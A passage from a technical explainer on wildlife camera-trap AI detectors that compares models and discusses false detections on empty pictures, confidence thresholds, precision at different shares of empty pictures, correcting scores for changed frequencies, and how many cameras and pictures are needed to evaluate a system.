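| YOLO26x, regional, one stage | 75.5% | 54.7% |

The YOLO detectors learned from the same regional pictures as the two-stage model but missed the animal in about a quarter of the test pictures. The two-stage model also had the advantage of the much larger collections used to train MegaDetector and its pretrained classifier. SpeciesNet usually found the animal but often gave it a broader label that was still correct, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Every test picture contained an animal, so a model that reported an animal in every picture would have scored 100% in the first column.

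Regional training helped less in Britain, where Fergus adapted DeepFaune, a European two-stage model, to 28 British classes. When a broad label such as "squirrel" counted as correct, the adapted model was right on 88.8% of pictures and the latest DeepFaune on 91.4%. When only the exact species counted, the adapted model was still right on 88.8%, but DeepFaune was right on only 56.5% because it has no separate labels for several British species. Adapting the model with a tenth of the training crops, about 150 per class, gave almost the same results at new sites, so the group may not need a large collection of its own.

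### Rocks and branches labelled as animals

In Idaho, MegaDetector drew boxes around rocks and branches. Beery, Morris and Yang reduced these errors by deleting detections that stayed in the same position across many consecutive pictures. This filter suits a fixed camera, although it could also delete a sleeping animal. Boscoe and colleagues also report false detections caused by swaying branches, rocks and trees that resemble antlers.

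A classifier with only animal classes can't correct such mistakes. In the British test, the adapted model gave an animal label to 848 of the 2,857 empty pictures, including "cat" for 188 and "sheep" for 80. Adapting a newer classifier changed some of the labels, but the same 848 pictures still got an animal label. To prepare the training crops, Fergus had discarded every detection that matched no labelled animal. Once someone had removed any that showed unlabelled animals, the discarded crops could have served as examples for a "no animal" class.

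High overall accuracy on the test partly hides this fault because only 14% of the test pictures are empty. The table shows how precise each model's animal labels would be if 96% were empty, as in Oregon, and the other rates stayed the same. Precision here means the share of pictures labeled as animals that contain any animal, even if the species is wrong.

| Model | Animal pictures given an animal label | Empty pictures given an animal label | Precision, 14% empty | Precision, 96% empty |
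|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted DeepFaune | 99.4% | 29.7% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepFaune | 96.5% | 11.3% | 98% | 26% |
| SpeciesNet | 98.2% | 7.4% | 99% | 36% |

These projections may be too pessimistic or too optimistic, because the empty pictures in the test came from bursts that experts had labelled with an animal, and pictures triggered by wind could look different. The test also favours SpeciesNet, because Fergus used the detector inside it to select most of the empty pictures before checking them by hand. At least five of the 48 apparent false detections that Fergus examined showed an animal missing from the labels.

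### Setting the threshold

The group can reduce false detections by raising the detector's confidence threshold, but it will then miss more animals. Suppose that at some threshold the detector has a recall of 95%, meaning that it finds an animal in 95% of the pictures that contain one, and makes false detections in 5% of empty pictures. If *a* is the share of pictures with animals, then

precision = 0.95*a* / (0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*))

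The table applies this to 10,000 pictures.

| Share empty | Pictures with animals | Correct detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,500 | 2,375 | 375 | 86% |
| 96% | 400 | 380 | 480 | 44% |
| 98% | 200 | 190 | 490 | 28% |

The detector has the same recall and false detection rate in every row. To keep 86% precision when 98% of the pictures are empty, it could make at most 30 false detections in 9,800 empty pictures, a rate of 0.3%.

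Raising the threshold might produce results like these invented ones, again for 10,000 pictures of which 98% are empty.

| Threshold | Recall | False detections in empty pictures | Animal pictures missed | Pictures to check | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 5% | 10 | 680 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 20 | 278 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.3% | 50 | 179 | 84% |

If someone checks every detection, the lowest threshold is probably the best choice despite its poor precision. It leaves only 680 of the 10,000 pictures to check and misses only ten with animals. Boscoe and colleagues also prefer too many detections to too few, because their students can correct them. But some detections have an immediate effect. One project in Kenya, described in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, opens a valve on the water supply to a shared well whenever its system detects an elephant.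 A high threshold makes more sense there if opening the valve for a rock causes serious problems.

High recall can be impractical. When the threshold was low enough for the 2018 detectors to find 95% of the animals, only 1% of their detections were correct.

The group should choose the threshold using validation pictures with a realistic share of empty ones. In the British study, Fergus tuned the thresholds on 4,626 validation pictures, none of them empty, so the tuning couldn't account for false detections in empty scenes. The tuning raised the detector's threshold from 0.25 to 0.50. In the test, this reduced the number of empty pictures labelled as animals, but macro recall (recall averaged over species) fell from 0.866 to 0.813 and overall accuracy hardly changed.

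### Correcting scores for a change in frequency

A model's scores also depend on how common the object was in its training set. When only that frequency changes, the visible evidence still multiplies the odds by the same amount, so the correction is

corrected odds = model's odds / selection ratio

The selection ratio in the pasture example is 81. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 81 gives odds of 1 to 9, so the corrected probability is 0.10. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which the same division reduces to 1.22 to 1, a corrected probability of 0.55.

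Suppose that 75% of the wildlife group's training pictures are empty but 98% of the new ones will be. The odds that a picture contains an animal then fall from 1:3 to 1:49, a factor of 49/3, or about 16.3. Dividing the odds implied by each score by this factor lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.36 and a score of 0.99 to 0.86. Precision falls from 86% to 28% because the ratio of correct to false detections shrinks by the same factor, from 6.3:1 to 0.39:1.

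The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. In the pasture example, a corrected cutoff of 0.50 is the same as an original cutoff of 0.988. The correction makes the model report sheep less readily, but doesn't improve its ability to distinguish a sheep from a pale rock.

The calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the training-like pictures with a score of 0.90 contain the object. If only 95% of the pictures with a score of 0.99 contained sheep, the true odds would be 19 to 1 and the corrected probability would be 0.19 instead of 0.55. Some training methods are designed to alter the scores. The British classifier, for example, used label smoothing, which set its training target for the right class at about 0.90 instead of 1. Its training also showed rare species more often than they occurred in the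 collection, so the collection's frequencies would give the wrong ratio. The group can check calibration by sorting validation pictures into bands by score and counting how many in each band contain an animal.

The calculation also assumes that pictures within each class look the same as before. Animals must be as easy to see at the new cameras as at the old ones, and empty scenes must not resemble animals more often. A new camera pointed at an antler-shaped branch violates this assumption, and no single ratio can correct its scores. Jeon and colleagues found that backgrounds and species frequencies often change together, even at a fixed camera.

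Their gentler retraining method makes a related correction through its loss function, balanced softmax. During training, this function multiplies e to the power of each species' score by the number of training pictures of that species. The model omits those numbers when in use, which removes the advantage of common species. Balanced softmax alone improved accuracy by less than 1%, as did training only small added weights. Combining the two helped much more.

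The group also needs to estimate the new frequency. If it labels 500 randomly chosen pictures from the new cameras and finds animals in ten, the estimate is 2%, but the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.7%. A score of 0.99 could then correspond to a corrected probability from about 0.74 to 0.92. The estimate would be even less certain if some of the pictures came from the same burst.

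### Deciding whether to accept the system

The group now runs the complete system, with its threshold fixed, on the eight test cameras. Suppose it makes false detections in 0.3% of the empty pictures at seven cameras and 12% at the eighth, where a dead branch hangs in view. Eight cameras are too few to predict how many of the 30 new cameras will have the same problem. With one affected camera in eight, the 95% confidence interval for the share of affected cameras runs from less than 1% to 53%.

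Comparisons between models are equally sensitive to the number of places. Fergus estimated the uncertainty of DeepFaune's 2.6-point lead over the adapted British model by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test data and recalculating the lead. Sampling bursts of pictures gave a range of 1.8 to 3.3 points. Sampling the volunteers who contributed the pictures, as a rough substitute for sites, widened the range to −0.2 to 4.6 points. On 1,850 pictures from volunteers whose pictures had no exact copies in the training archive, the lead disappeared.

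If the group adds a filter for repeated positions because of the branch, it should test the change on other cameras, such as the first few new ones. Checking the detections from those cameras will measure precision but not recall, because the missed animals are in the discarded pictures. A small sample of discarded pictures won't give a reliable estimate of recall either. If 98% of 10,000 pictures are empty and recall is 95%, about 9,300 pictures are discarded, and only ten of them contain an animal. A random sample of 300 would contain no animal about 72% of the time, and about 28% of the time even if recall were only 80%. To measure recall, the group has to label every picture from at least a few of the new cameras, and do so again when the season changes.
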